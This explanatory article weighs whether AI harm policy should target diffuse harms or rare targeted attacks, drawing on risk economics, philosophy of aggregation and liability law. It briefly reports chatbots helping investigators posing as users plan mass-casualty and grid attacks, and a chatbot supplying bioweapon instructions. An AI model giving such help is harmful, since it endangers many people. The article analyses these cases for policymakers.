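# Should AI harm policy target diffuse effects or rare targeted attacks?

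## What diffuse harms and targeted attacks are

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people in very different ways, and legislatures have begun to write separate laws for these harms. A *diffuse harm* affects very many people, hurts each of them only a little, and often has no identifiable victim or single cause. A *targeted attack* is a deliberate act by an identifiable person or group against a chosen victim or objective. An American election campaign and an Indian terrorism case provide examples of the two, respectively.

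Before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, AI-made political advertisements spread through voters' feeds. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 of them worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The group thought its figure was almost certainly low because AI use is hard to detect. One video, which eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) describes as hyper-real, shows a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". It is a *deepfake*, an AI-made or AI-altered recording that falsely appears to show a real person or event. Many of the advertisements do not disclose their use of AI. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of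 spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute this to a patchwork of state laws.

A viewer who scrolls past one of these clips is barely harmed, but many clips together may lead people to doubt genuine recordings too, so that a politician caught on a real tape can dismiss it as fake. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) call this by its common name, the "liar's dividend", in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). The liar's dividend is an *ambient effect*, a diffuse harm that works by changing shared conditions, such as trust in recordings, rather than by acting on a chosen person.

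The Indian case began in November 2025, when an anti-terrorism squad in the state of Gujarat broke up an alleged plot to poison crowds with ricin, a toxin from castor seeds. India's public radio news service, News On AIR (2026), reported that federal investigators have since charged a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) relays an assessment by the company Indago Technologies that the doctor used ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot for research. He had not managed to isolate the toxin. The chatbot's known part in the plot is therefore small, and the evidence for it comes from one private assessment. But in November 2026, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had obtained help planning attacks from four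 leading chatbots.

Legislators have limited time and regulators have limited budgets, so they have to decide which AI harms to deal with first. AI-generated fakes affect nearly everyone a little, while a would-be poisoner will probably fail but might kill a great many people. Some people who work on AI policy prioritize fakes and similar harms, some prioritize the poisoner, and others think the choice itself is a mistake. "Diffuse" and "targeted" are not really opposites, so the question needs to be broken down before anyone can answer it.

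### Four properties in one contrast

Diffuse harms and targeted attacks differ in how many people they affect, how badly they hurt each person, how often they happen, and whether anyone intends them. These properties can vary independently.

The number of people harmed does not cleanly separate diffuse harms from targeted attacks, since a successful mass poisoning would also harm many people. How the victims are spread across events matters too. A million events with one victim each harm as many people as one event with a million victims, but in the first case every victim has an injury of their own and a particular person to report, whereas voters whose trust in recordings has slipped a little have neither.

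The severity of harm to each person is easiest to measure when the harm is death. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) separates *tangible* harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from *intangible* harm, such as psychological injury or loss of trust. The framework comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, whose annotators had worked through about 100 reported AI incidents. The annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI-driven camera kept following an official's bald head instead of the ball, which could be classed as an inconvenience to the fans or an emotional harm to the official. Comparisons of lost lives with lost trust therefore rely on data of very unequal quality. Small harms to each person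 can also add up to a large harm overall. Some scholars argue that many lesser harms can together push a society past a point of collapse, which they call accumulative risk.

Requests for help with biological weapons and poisons are far more common than actual plots to use them. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make and use such weapons and poisons, though some may have been testing the system. An Indian defence institute that Alexe cites counts more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the plotters' preparations were crude. People who worry about such attacks are worried about *tail risk*, the part of expected loss that comes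 from very rare and very large events, and a few decades without a mass killing of this kind is only weak evidence about that risk.

Intent is the least clear-cut of the four. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, sorts incidents into intentional and unintentional ones but warns that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm in the middle. A person can also intend one result of an act and be indifferent to another. Whoever made the Senate video presumably meant to damage the candidate, but may not have wanted to make voters distrust video in general.

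### The cases between the corners

Harms vary in how many people they affect, how severe they are, how common they are, and whether they are intended. If each property took only two values, there would be sixteen combinations. The usual debate has names for only two of them, mild, diffuse harms and rare, severe, targeted ones, but several of the harms legislators face fit neither description.

| Case | People hit by one event | Harm to each | How often | Intent |
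|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled political fakes | Whole audiences | Slight | Common | To sway votes; lost trust is a by-product |
| Mass poisoning planned with a chatbot | Potentially very many | Death or serious illness | Very rare | To kill |
| Deepfake nudes | Usually one | Often serious | Common | Deliberate, against a chosen person |
| AI failure in a power grid (invented case) | Up to a whole region | From discomfort to death | Rare | None |
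| Voice-clone fraud | One person or firm | From a small loss to ruin | Common | To steal |
| Dutch welfare-fraud model | Thousands of families | Debt and false accusation | One system, many decisions | No evident wish to harm |

Deepfake nudes are the clearest example of a targeted attack that is not rare. Each one is an attack on a chosen victim. They are a form of *nonconsensual intimate imagery* (NCII), which means sexual or nude images, real or AI-made, shared without the consent of the person shown. Hoffmann found dozens of such incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and notes a surge since "nudify" apps became easy to find. The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. People will overlook these attacks if they think of targeted attacks only as bioweapons or classify every deepfake as misinformation.

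In the hypothetical power-grid case, an AI system that balances supply and demand misreads its sensors and cuts off a region in midwinter. People could die even though nobody attacked them. The Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are a similar real case. Hoffmann and Frase count an algorithmic system among the factors implicated. Rules designed around malicious users would not cover such accidents. Accidents also differ from attacks because attackers can study the safeguards and look for ways around them.

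Voice-clone fraud consists of targeted attacks that together cause diffuse harm. A caller uses an AI copy of a relative's or manager's voice to ask for money, and each theft has a thief, a victim and a sum. CSET cites an early example of deepfake fraud, a 2019 scam that took €220,000 from a British firm. If 100,000 households each lost $300 (invented figures), the total would be $30 million, but hardly any household would find it worth hiring a lawyer. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that lawsuits work poorly for people whose losses are individually small but collectively large.

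Journalists revealed in 2018 that the Dutch tax authority, using a risk-prediction system, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. Many fell into debt. The model flagged immigrant families disproportionately because it treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. The harm was widespread and severe, and it came from the agency's routine work.

Even the Senate video fits both categories. It is a targeted attack on the candidate and a small part of a diffuse harm to the electorate. A law can protect either the candidate or the electorate, and that choice determines who may complain and what they have to show.

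### How existing classifications sort AI harms

Most published classifications do not record these differences, because they sort harms by subject matter. Curl and Rozenshtein divide AI harms into six categories: misinformation, bias in automated decisions, privacy and surveillance, economic harm, security threats, and psychological harm. Their category for disinformation and deepfakes includes a joke-like fake of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket, false images of Kamala Harris, and fake sexual images of private people. The pope image and the sexual images have little in common beyond the software used to make them. Their security category ranges from mass phishing emails to biological and nuclear weapons. They present the list as illustrative, with overlapping entries, and it is a sensible arrangement for a lawmaker who wants to find the relevant statutes.

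CSET's framework has the same gap for a different reason. Hoffmann and Frase knew that severity and spread mattered but left both to future work because metrics for them, especially for intangible harms, were still being studied. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has since built on CSET's categories and added a five-level severity scale, from negligible to catastrophic. But it rates incidents one at a time, and its makers say it therefore misses diffuse harms that build up across many events.

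A larger scheme from the same group comes closest to this distinction in how it treats intent. *The AI risk repository* (2026) describes a database of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, one part of the scheme records whether a human or an AI system causes a risk, whether it does so on purpose, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The other part sorts risks by subject into seven domains. Neither part records how many people a risk affects, how severely or how often, and a single subdomain includes fraud, plagiarism and humiliating sexual imagery.

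Counting entries in an incident database cannot show whether diffuse harms or targeted attacks do more damage, because a harm without a discrete event never becomes an entry. Hoffmann makes this point about the effects of AI companions on human relationships. The AI Incident Database also depends on journalists, so it over-represents eye-catching incidents. Its totals are useful for learning how AI harms happen, but they are a poor guide to which harms should take priority.

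### The parts of a law

A subject label leaves out as much about a statute as it does about a harm. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by Curl and Rozenshtein's count, and the press calls nearly all of them "AI legislation". A more informative description of each law would state what triggers it, who has duties under it, what must be proved, what remedy it provides, and who enforces it.

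The *trigger* is the fact that makes a duty or penalty apply. Under the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, a victim's notice triggers a platform's duty to remove an intimate image. California's law on *frontier models*, the general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, uses the size of the training run, which a developer knows before anyone is hurt. Using training size as the trigger is contentious. In the incidents Hoffmann studied, harm correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, so a computing threshold misses much of the recorded harm. Defenders of the threshold can reply that it is meant to guard against events not yet on record, such as those that meet the statutory definition of catastrophic risk.

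The *duty-bearer* is whoever must act or refrain from acting. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the candidates as a chain that runs from chip makers through cloud companies, data suppliers and model developers to the businesses that deploy AI, the platforms that carry its output, and end users. A duty near the start of the chain can address harms caused by people who are anonymous or abroad, but it is imprecise because a chip or a general-purpose model has both good and bad uses. A duty near the end can be precise if someone is able to watch what users do.

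The four properties also affect *what must be proved*. A criminal case usually requires evidence of the defendant's state of mind, and a civil case requires an injury and a causal link. A case about a deepfake nude can meet both requirements, but it is hard to meet either when the harm is distrust produced by a thousand clips together, because the injury is to society more than to any one plaintiff. Some laws avoid this difficulty by punishing the breach of a duty, such as a failure to publish a safety plan, whether or not harm followed.

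An *ex ante rule*, such as a requirement to test a model before release, applies before any harm occurs. An *ex post remedy*, such as damages, prosecution or removal of an image, responds to harm that has happened. Curl and Rozenshtein favour prevention where the harm is hard to reverse or happens too fast for a response, but they note that someone has to predict the harm and that the rule may be too broad. Liability applies after harm but also helps prevent it, because the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful.

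Finally, the *enforcer* is a prosecutor, a regulator, or a victim who sues. Under the Take It Down Act, prosecutors pursue people who publish the images, and the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, pursues platforms. An enforcer needs legal authority, expertise, money, and a way to detect violations. Detection is important because research on deterrence finds that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity.

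### Three limits on American laws

US law adds three constraints of its own, and they bear unevenly on the different kinds of harm.

*Strict scrutiny* is the constitutional test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, meaning it restricts no more speech than necessary. Political speech receives the strongest protection, so a ban on deceptive election videos is harder to defend under this test than a rule about testing models.

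Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. It does not protect the user who made the post, and it does not affect federal criminal law. It is less settled how far Section 230 covers material generated by a company's own AI model, since the protection applies to content that someone else provided.

*Preemption* occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can override state rules explicitly, or a court can find that a state rule conflicts with a federal one. Section 230, for example, overrides inconsistent state laws. States have written most American AI statutes, including those on frontier models, so a single act of Congress could override many of them at once, with or without replacing them.

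## How to weigh many small harms against a few grave ones

The usual way to compare risks is by *expected loss*, the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the harm if it happens. The following example uses invented figures and measures harm in healthy life-years, a unit from health economics in which a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health counts as less.

Suppose AI-made fakes and similar nuisances take 0.0005 of a healthy life-year, or a little over four hours, from each of 200 million people every year. The total is 100,000 life-years a year. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 100,000 people, each of whom would have lived another 30 years. The attack would destroy 3 million life-years, so the expected loss is 1% of that, or 30,000 a year. On these figures, the diffuse harm is more than three times as large.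 The two would be equal if the attack killed about 333,000 people.

They would also be equal if the fakes cost each person 1.3 hours a year instead of four. Nobody can measure the harm of mild distrust that finely, and hours of healthy life may not be the right unit for it.

### What a policy can change

No law eliminates a harm entirely, so the total size of each harm is a poor guide to which law to pass. For example, a labelling rule that cut the diffuse harm by 2% would save 2,000 life-years a year, while a security rule that halved the chance of the attack would save 15,000, even though the diffuse harm is larger in total. The labelling rule would have to cut the diffuse harm by 15% to save as many. Cost matters too, since a security rule that cost ten times as much as the labelling rule would save fewer life-years per dollar.

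The security rule's advantage depends on two doubtful numbers. One is the share of attack risk that comes from AI, which depends on *uplift*, the added ability to do harm that a person gains from using an AI model rather than other resources. Researchers have begun to measure uplift in trials. If AI accounts for only a tenth of the attack risk, a rule that halves AI's contribution saves 1,500 life-years, fewer than the labels do.

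The other is the yearly probability of an attack. With the rest of the example unchanged, the security rule is better only if that probability is above about 1 in 750. The decades without a mass poisoning don't show whether it is, because 45 years without one would be 64% likely at a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and 94% likely at 1 in 750. Most of those years also predate chatbots.

Lacking good data, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts for their judgment over three rounds. The experts could read each other's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization. If companies and governments added no new safeguards, the experts estimated a 21.0% chance that AI-enabled weapons and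 cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and a 12.8% chance that false information would. With cost-effective safeguards, the estimates fell to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and to between 5% and 10% for false information.

The experts therefore expected safeguards to lower the first risk by about 9 percentage points and the second by 3 to 8. This only weakly supports the flipped ranking, because a risk that starts higher has more room to fall, and each expert may have pictured different safeguards. The survey's "false information" category also covers only what AI systems spread inadvertently, and deliberate disinformation is a separate entry. Still, the experts gave a mostly diffuse harm a substantial chance of ending in catastrophe, so it would be a mistake to assume that only attacks carry that risk.

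### Heavy tails

The worked example assumed that every attack kills exactly 100,000 people. Real events vary in size, and for some kinds of event the very largest account for much of the total harm. Statisticians call these distributions *heavy-tailed*, and economists often write "fat-tailed". The standard model is the Pareto distribution. If *m* is the size of the smallest event counted, the chance that an event is larger than *x* is

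P(size > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α

The exponent α (alpha) controls how quickly large events become rare, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the average event has size α*m*/(α − 1), where *m* is the minimum size, and events larger than *k* times *m* contribute a share *k*^(1 − α) of the expected loss. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

| Exponent α | Events over 1,000 times the minimum | Their share of expected loss |
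|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 1 in 4,000 | 25% |
| 1.4 | 1 in 16,000 | 6% |
| 1.6 | 1 in 63,000 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

If losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1.1, the largest 1 in 2,000 events account for half the expected loss. A record of 100 events has about a 95% chance of containing none of these, so the historical average will usually be much too low. With an exponent of 2, leaving out the largest 1 in 2,000 events would barely change the expected loss.

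Deaths from terrorism seem to have a heavy tail. Clauset (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, reports an exponent for attacks with at least ten deaths that corresponds to 1.4 ± 0.2 in the table. Attacks with more than 10,000 deaths would then contribute about 6% of expected deaths, but the margin of error allows anything from 1.6% to 25%. These percentages assume that the curve continues well beyond the deadliest attack on record. According to *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, which covers attacks since 1968, the worst attacks follow the same curve as ordinary ones. A forecaster who used a thin-tailed model would badly underestimate future casualties.

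AI has no comparable record from which to estimate an exponent. *Dark Speculation* (2025) models catastrophic loss as a rate of events combined with a distribution of losses per event, and notes that even this simple model is useless until someone can specify that distribution. Climate scientists can use physical models for the equivalent task. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports early signs from insurance that AI incidents are getting rarer per unit of use while the largest losses from a single incident grow. If that continues and nobody controls these extreme losses, one claim could exceed the premiums from all of an insurer's other policies, and selling more policies would only add to the danger.

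### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known case for letting unlikely but extreme outcomes determine policy in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He wrote about climate change, but his argument applies to any risk whose worst outcomes have no known limit.

Weitzman's argument starts from uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary, which analysts have to estimate from limited data. Allowing for error in that estimate turns a thin-tailed bell curve into a fat-tailed one, in which probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. In the standard economic model of welfare, an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer society, and its value grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. Weitzman multiplied the probability of each outcome by the value of an extra dollar in it and found that the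 total was infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it implies that society should give up nearly everything it has to slightly reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Weitzman didn't take it literally. He capped the loss by assigning a value to the survival of civilization, much as regulators assign a value to preventing one death. If that value is 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, it would be worth giving up about 83% of consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If it is 100 times, the share falls to 33%. Nobody knows which value to use, and Weitzman concluded that analysts should admit this rather than treat small, uncertain probabilities as zero. He listed "runaway computer systems" among other catastrophes that might deserve the same analysis, though he thought climate change was more worrying and conceded that this judgment might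 be little more than intuition.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought the assumptions were too strong. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that in the standard welfare model, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision, and no real society behaves like that. Fat tails alone don't produce the infinite result, because the tail has to be very fat or people have to be extremely averse to risk.

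Nordhaus also suggested a test, in which a planner decides how far buildings should stand from a geological fault by considering the worst earthquake in 100 years, then the worst in 1,000, and so on. The planner can stop once the safe distance levels off, but if it keeps growing, the tail dominates the decision. As in the worked example, though, even a terrible tail makes no difference to the choice of policy if none of the options can change it. This is the most important objection for AI, because the effect of rules on the worst attacks is as uncertain as the attacks themselves.

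Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, showed that Weitzman's infinite result disappears if the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling. With some ceilings, a thin-tailed risk even justifies more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it puts more probability on outcomes that are bad but not extreme. Weitzman had anticipated the ceiling and argued that it replaces infinity with a very large number, whose size depends on where the analyst sets the ceiling. Pindyck's other objection is harder to answer. If there are twelve possible catastrophes and each on its own would justify spending 10% of national income, addressing all of them would take 120%. An advocate of spending to prevent AI attacks therefore has to show that this deserves the money more than preventing pandemics or nuclear terrorism does, and not just that the risk has a fat tail.

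### Neglect of probability

Weitzman worried that analysts ignore rare disasters, whereas the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried that the public and legislators fixate on them. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. A cautious person might pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing $900, but it would make no sense to pay the same amount if the risk were 1 in 100,000. Governments that respond to public fear can end up with costly rules that prevent very little harm. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) uses terrorism as its main example, where public fear can far exceed the harm weighted by its probability. A poisoner using a chatbot is the sort of vivid threat that could have the same effect.

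Other legal scholars, including Clayton Gillette and James Krier, defend the public, arguing that ordinary people have their own form of rationality and care about things that expert counts of deaths leave out. Sunstein accepts that people sometimes have good reasons of this kind, but not that these reasons excuse ignoring probability. He concedes more when nobody can assign a probability at all, because planning for the worst case may then be sensible. His criticism is therefore strongest where the odds are fairly well known, as with plane crashes, and much weaker where experts can't tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 750.

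People can also neglect the risk of a rare disaster. Those living on flood plains are less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, and the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake, then declines as memories fade. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein therefore recommends reminding overly complacent people of past disasters. Nobody can remember a mass killing planned with a chatbot, so the public may fear one too much or not think about it at all.

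### The prevention paradox

In 1985, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a different mistake, which people make about mild, common risks. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. The risk was at least 13 per 1,000 births for mothers aged 40 or over and 0.7 per 1,000 for mothers under 30. The older mothers had 1% of all babies and 13% of those with the syndrome. The younger mothers had 51% of the babies with the syndrome, despite their lower risk, because they had 78% of all babies.

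Doctors can respond to a disease by finding and treating the people at highest risk, or by slightly lowering everyone's risk. Rose calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to high blood pressure, though most people would have been fine without the reduction. This is the *prevention paradox*. A measure can greatly benefit a population while doing almost nothing for any one member of it, which makes it hard to persuade people to accept it.

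ChatGPT's users are a population of this kind. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. These shares are tiny, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the first amounts to 1.2 million people a week and the second to 560,000, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

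These figures do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, because many of these users would have been in distress anyway. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who did not use it. The chatbot may have helped some and made others worse. The count also includes false alarms, which OpenAI tolerates in order to miss fewer real cases. One family alleges that ChatGPT guided their teenage son to suicide, but a court would have to judge that case on its own evidence.

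Rose's arithmetic does matter for where to put safeguards. Suppose users with signs of suicidal planning are 100 times as likely as other users to come to serious harm (an invented ratio). A safeguard that worked perfectly for them would still prevent only about 13% of the cases of serious harm. OpenAI has used both of Rose's strategies, with crisis hotlines for people in danger and changes to the default model for everyone. It estimates that unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm fell by 65%. That estimate covers the model's replies and doesn't measure what happened to users.

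A measure applied to everyone has to be very safe, because even a small side effect can outweigh a small benefit. Rose pointed to a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol drug that apparently killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications affected only about one patient in 1,000 each year. A chatbot safeguard that occasionally turns away someone who needed an answer could also do more harm than good.

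A cause is also hard to detect when everyone is exposed to it. Rose observed that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was genetic. Researchers trying to measure the effect of AI fakes on voters have a similar problem, because it is hard to find voters who have never seen any.

### Whether small harms add up

All these calculations count a life-year the same whether one person loses 30 of them or millions of people lose a few hours each. Many philosophers think this is wrong.

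T. M. Scanlon's best-known example is an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Heavy equipment has fallen on a worker named Jones, crushing his hand and giving him painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting its broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If it waits for the match to end, Jones will suffer for another hour. Scanlon holds that the station should free Jones at once, however many people are watching, because it must be able to justify its choice to each person separately and no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's. On his view, the viewers' complaints don't combine into a stronger one, because no single person suffers all of the harm.

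This approach has trouble when all the harms are grave. If rescuers can save either one person or five, most people think they should save the five, but each of the six has an equally strong claim. Scanlon replied that equal claims balance each other and the additional people break the tie. Zhang (2024) notes in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that critics remain unconvinced. A popular compromise is *limited aggregation*, on which claims add up only if each is serious enough relative to the gravest claim on the other side. On this view, many people each losing a leg might outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could.

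In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross rejects the compromise with a chain of comparisons. One death is less bad than some large number of mutilations, those mutilations are less bad than a larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on through broken ankles and sprains to mild headaches. If each step is right, and "better than" carries over from one step to the next, then enough headaches are worse than a death. Someone who rejects this conclusion could insist that one death is worse than the mutilation of everybody else in the universe, or deny that "better than" carries over. Norcross finds both harder to believe than the conclusion.

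Norcross's everyday example is the speed limit. Most people accept that a higher limit is sometimes worth having, even though a few people will die so that many can have more convenience. In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), he adds an argument from risk. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, because about five of them would die. But people readily run risks that small to avoid a day's headache. It seems to follow that one death is better than a great many headaches.

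Derek Parfit's case of the harmless torturers concerns harms too small to notice. A thousand torturers each press a button that turns up the current very slightly for all of a thousand victims. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together the presses leave every victim in agony. Parfit argued that each torturer acts wrongly, even though each could truthfully claim to have made no noticeable difference. People who each post one political fake could offer the same excuse.

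But Parfit's example supports a weaker conclusion than Norcross's. Each of Parfit's victims ends up in agony, so the small contributions add up within one person's life. Norcross adds up small harms across different people, none of whom is badly off. Someone who accepts limited aggregation can therefore condemn the torturers and still side with Jones. This matters for political fakes because it is unclear whether a thousand of them seriously harm any one voter or only slightly harm each of many.

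*Each Counts for One* (Muñoz, 2024) describes the dispute as a stalemate after 50 years, with each side claiming that only its own theory treats people as equals. Muñoz argues that equality favours neither side.

If Norcross is right, legislators can use expected loss much as the worked example does, and a large enough diffuse harm can take priority over an attack. Under limited aggregation, four hours of mild harm could never outweigh a death, however many people suffered it. Legislators would then prioritize attacks, along with common harms that are serious for each victim, such as many deepfake nudes and frauds that ruin a household.

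But an attack that may never happen has no identifiable victims yet. In the worked example, a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths among 200 million people gives each person a yearly risk of 5 in a million. If each victim would lose 30 years of life, the expected loss is about 1.3 hours per person. If legislators discount each person's claim by the probability that they will be killed, protection from the attack, like protection from fakes, becomes a small benefit to many people, and limited aggregation no longer gives it priority. If they instead consider what victims would lose if the attack happened, preventing it keeps its priority. But the same reasoning would count against raising any speed limit, since someone will eventually die as a result.

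## Which legal tools fit which kind of harm

A legislature's main choice in reducing AI harm is between lawsuits after the harm and safety regulation before it. In *Liability for Accidents*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2008) argues that lawsuits must be justified largely by the care they encourage, because ordinary insurance compensates victims much more cheaply.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought lawmakers had on the whole chosen sensibly, leaving typical accidents to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

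### How liability loses its force

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) puts the second and third conditions into one formula. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the company chooses the *x* that minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

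A company that always pays in full for the harm it causes faces exactly these costs, so self-interest leads it to take the right amount of care. But suppose that victims sue only with probability *q*, and that the company's assets are worth *y*. The company then minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. It takes too little care whenever *q* is below 1 or *h* is above *y*. With a diffuse harm the trouble is usually a small *q*, and with a catastrophe it is an *h* far larger than *y*.

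In a hypothetical case, a shopping chatbot steers 5 million users towards overpriced products, costing each of them $20, or $100 million in total. The company could fix the fault for $1 million. But no user will spend thousands of dollars on a lawsuit to recover $20, so the company expects to pay nothing and leaves the fault in place.

In the second case, a model helps an attacker kill 100,000 people. At $10 million per death, a round figure near those US regulators use, the loss is $1 trillion. The model's developer is worth $100 billion. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and the developer could halve it by spending $200 million a year on security. That would reduce society's expected losses by $500 million a year. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected losses would fall by only $50 million a year, and it doesn't spend the money.

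### The four conditions applied

Liability lets companies, which usually know their own products best, decide how much care to take, and it relies on victims to notice harm. The chatbot's users may never notice that they overpaid. The victim of a deepfake nude often does find out, so a notice-and-takedown duty can begin with a complaint. In the case of the attack, the developer understands the model, while a government may have secret intelligence about weapons and the people trying to build them. In an extension of Shavell's model to this kind of split knowledge, a required standard of care can correct the mistake when companies underestimate a danger that the regulator knows about.

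In the model, a regulator can't tell how much harm each company might do, so it has to set one standard for all of them, based on the average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little. A uniform rule works best when the companies it covers pose similar risks. A compute threshold is meant to identify such a group, though two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

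The chatbot company could pay $100 million in damages, a manageable sum for a business with millions of users. The developer could cover a tenth of the loss from the attack, and the attacker almost none of it. Lawyers call defendants who can't pay *judgment-proof*. Someone prepared to commit mass murder is also unlikely to worry about damages.

The chatbot company avoids lawsuits because each user has too little at stake to sue. After the attack, survivors and bereaved families would have strong reason to sue, but they would have to show that the model made a difference even though the attacker's crime was the direct cause of the deaths. They might be unable to prove this, in which case the developer would also avoid liability.

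Administrative cost is the only condition that favours liability for catastrophes. Liability creates no court costs until someone is hurt, while a regulator has to inspect companies every year. But that saving is trivial next to a $1 trillion loss. Separate lawsuits over the chatbot would be very expensive. Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits consume a dollar or more in costs for every dollar a victim receives.

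In the model, if liability still has some effect, the best policy is usually to combine it with regulation. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would alone, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires. If *q* or *y* is low enough, though, liability adds nothing to regulation. Much of the argument over AI liability is about whether lawmakers can raise these two numbers.

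### Suing over small losses

A *class action* raises *q* because one user sues on behalf of all 5 million, a lawyer works for a share of the $100 million, and the company faces liability for the full amount in one case.

*Statutory damages* help when a loss is real but hard to price. The legislature sets a fixed sum for each violation, so victims don't have to prove how much they lost. The sum can also make up for the victims who never sue. By Shavell's reasoning, if an injurer pays for only a fraction *q* of the harm it causes, damages for a harm *h* should be *h*/*q*. If 1 in 50 users overcharged by $20 would sue, each should get $1,000. But if a class action then brings in all 5 million users, the company owes $5 billion for $100 million of harm. Legislators who allow both therefore have to set the sum with class actions in mind.

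The US Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* shows how far the two remedies reach. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. They sued as a class under a law that provides statutory damages. The court allowed damages for the false flags only to the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to outside businesses. The rest had suffered only a risk of harm, which was not enough for damages in federal court. Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), cites the case as part of a trend that makes it harder for victims of privacy violations to get into court. A voter who has become slightly more suspicious of video would have a weaker claim than the people who were denied damages in this case.

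In *public enforcement*, a regulator or state attorney general brings the case, even if no single victim lost much. The government can fine a campaign for leaving a disclosure label off a political advertisement without showing that the advertisement fooled anyone. Public enforcement is limited by agency budgets and the difficulty of detecting violations. An agency with twenty lawyers will pursue a few large companies and ignore thousands of anonymous accounts.

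### Harm to society

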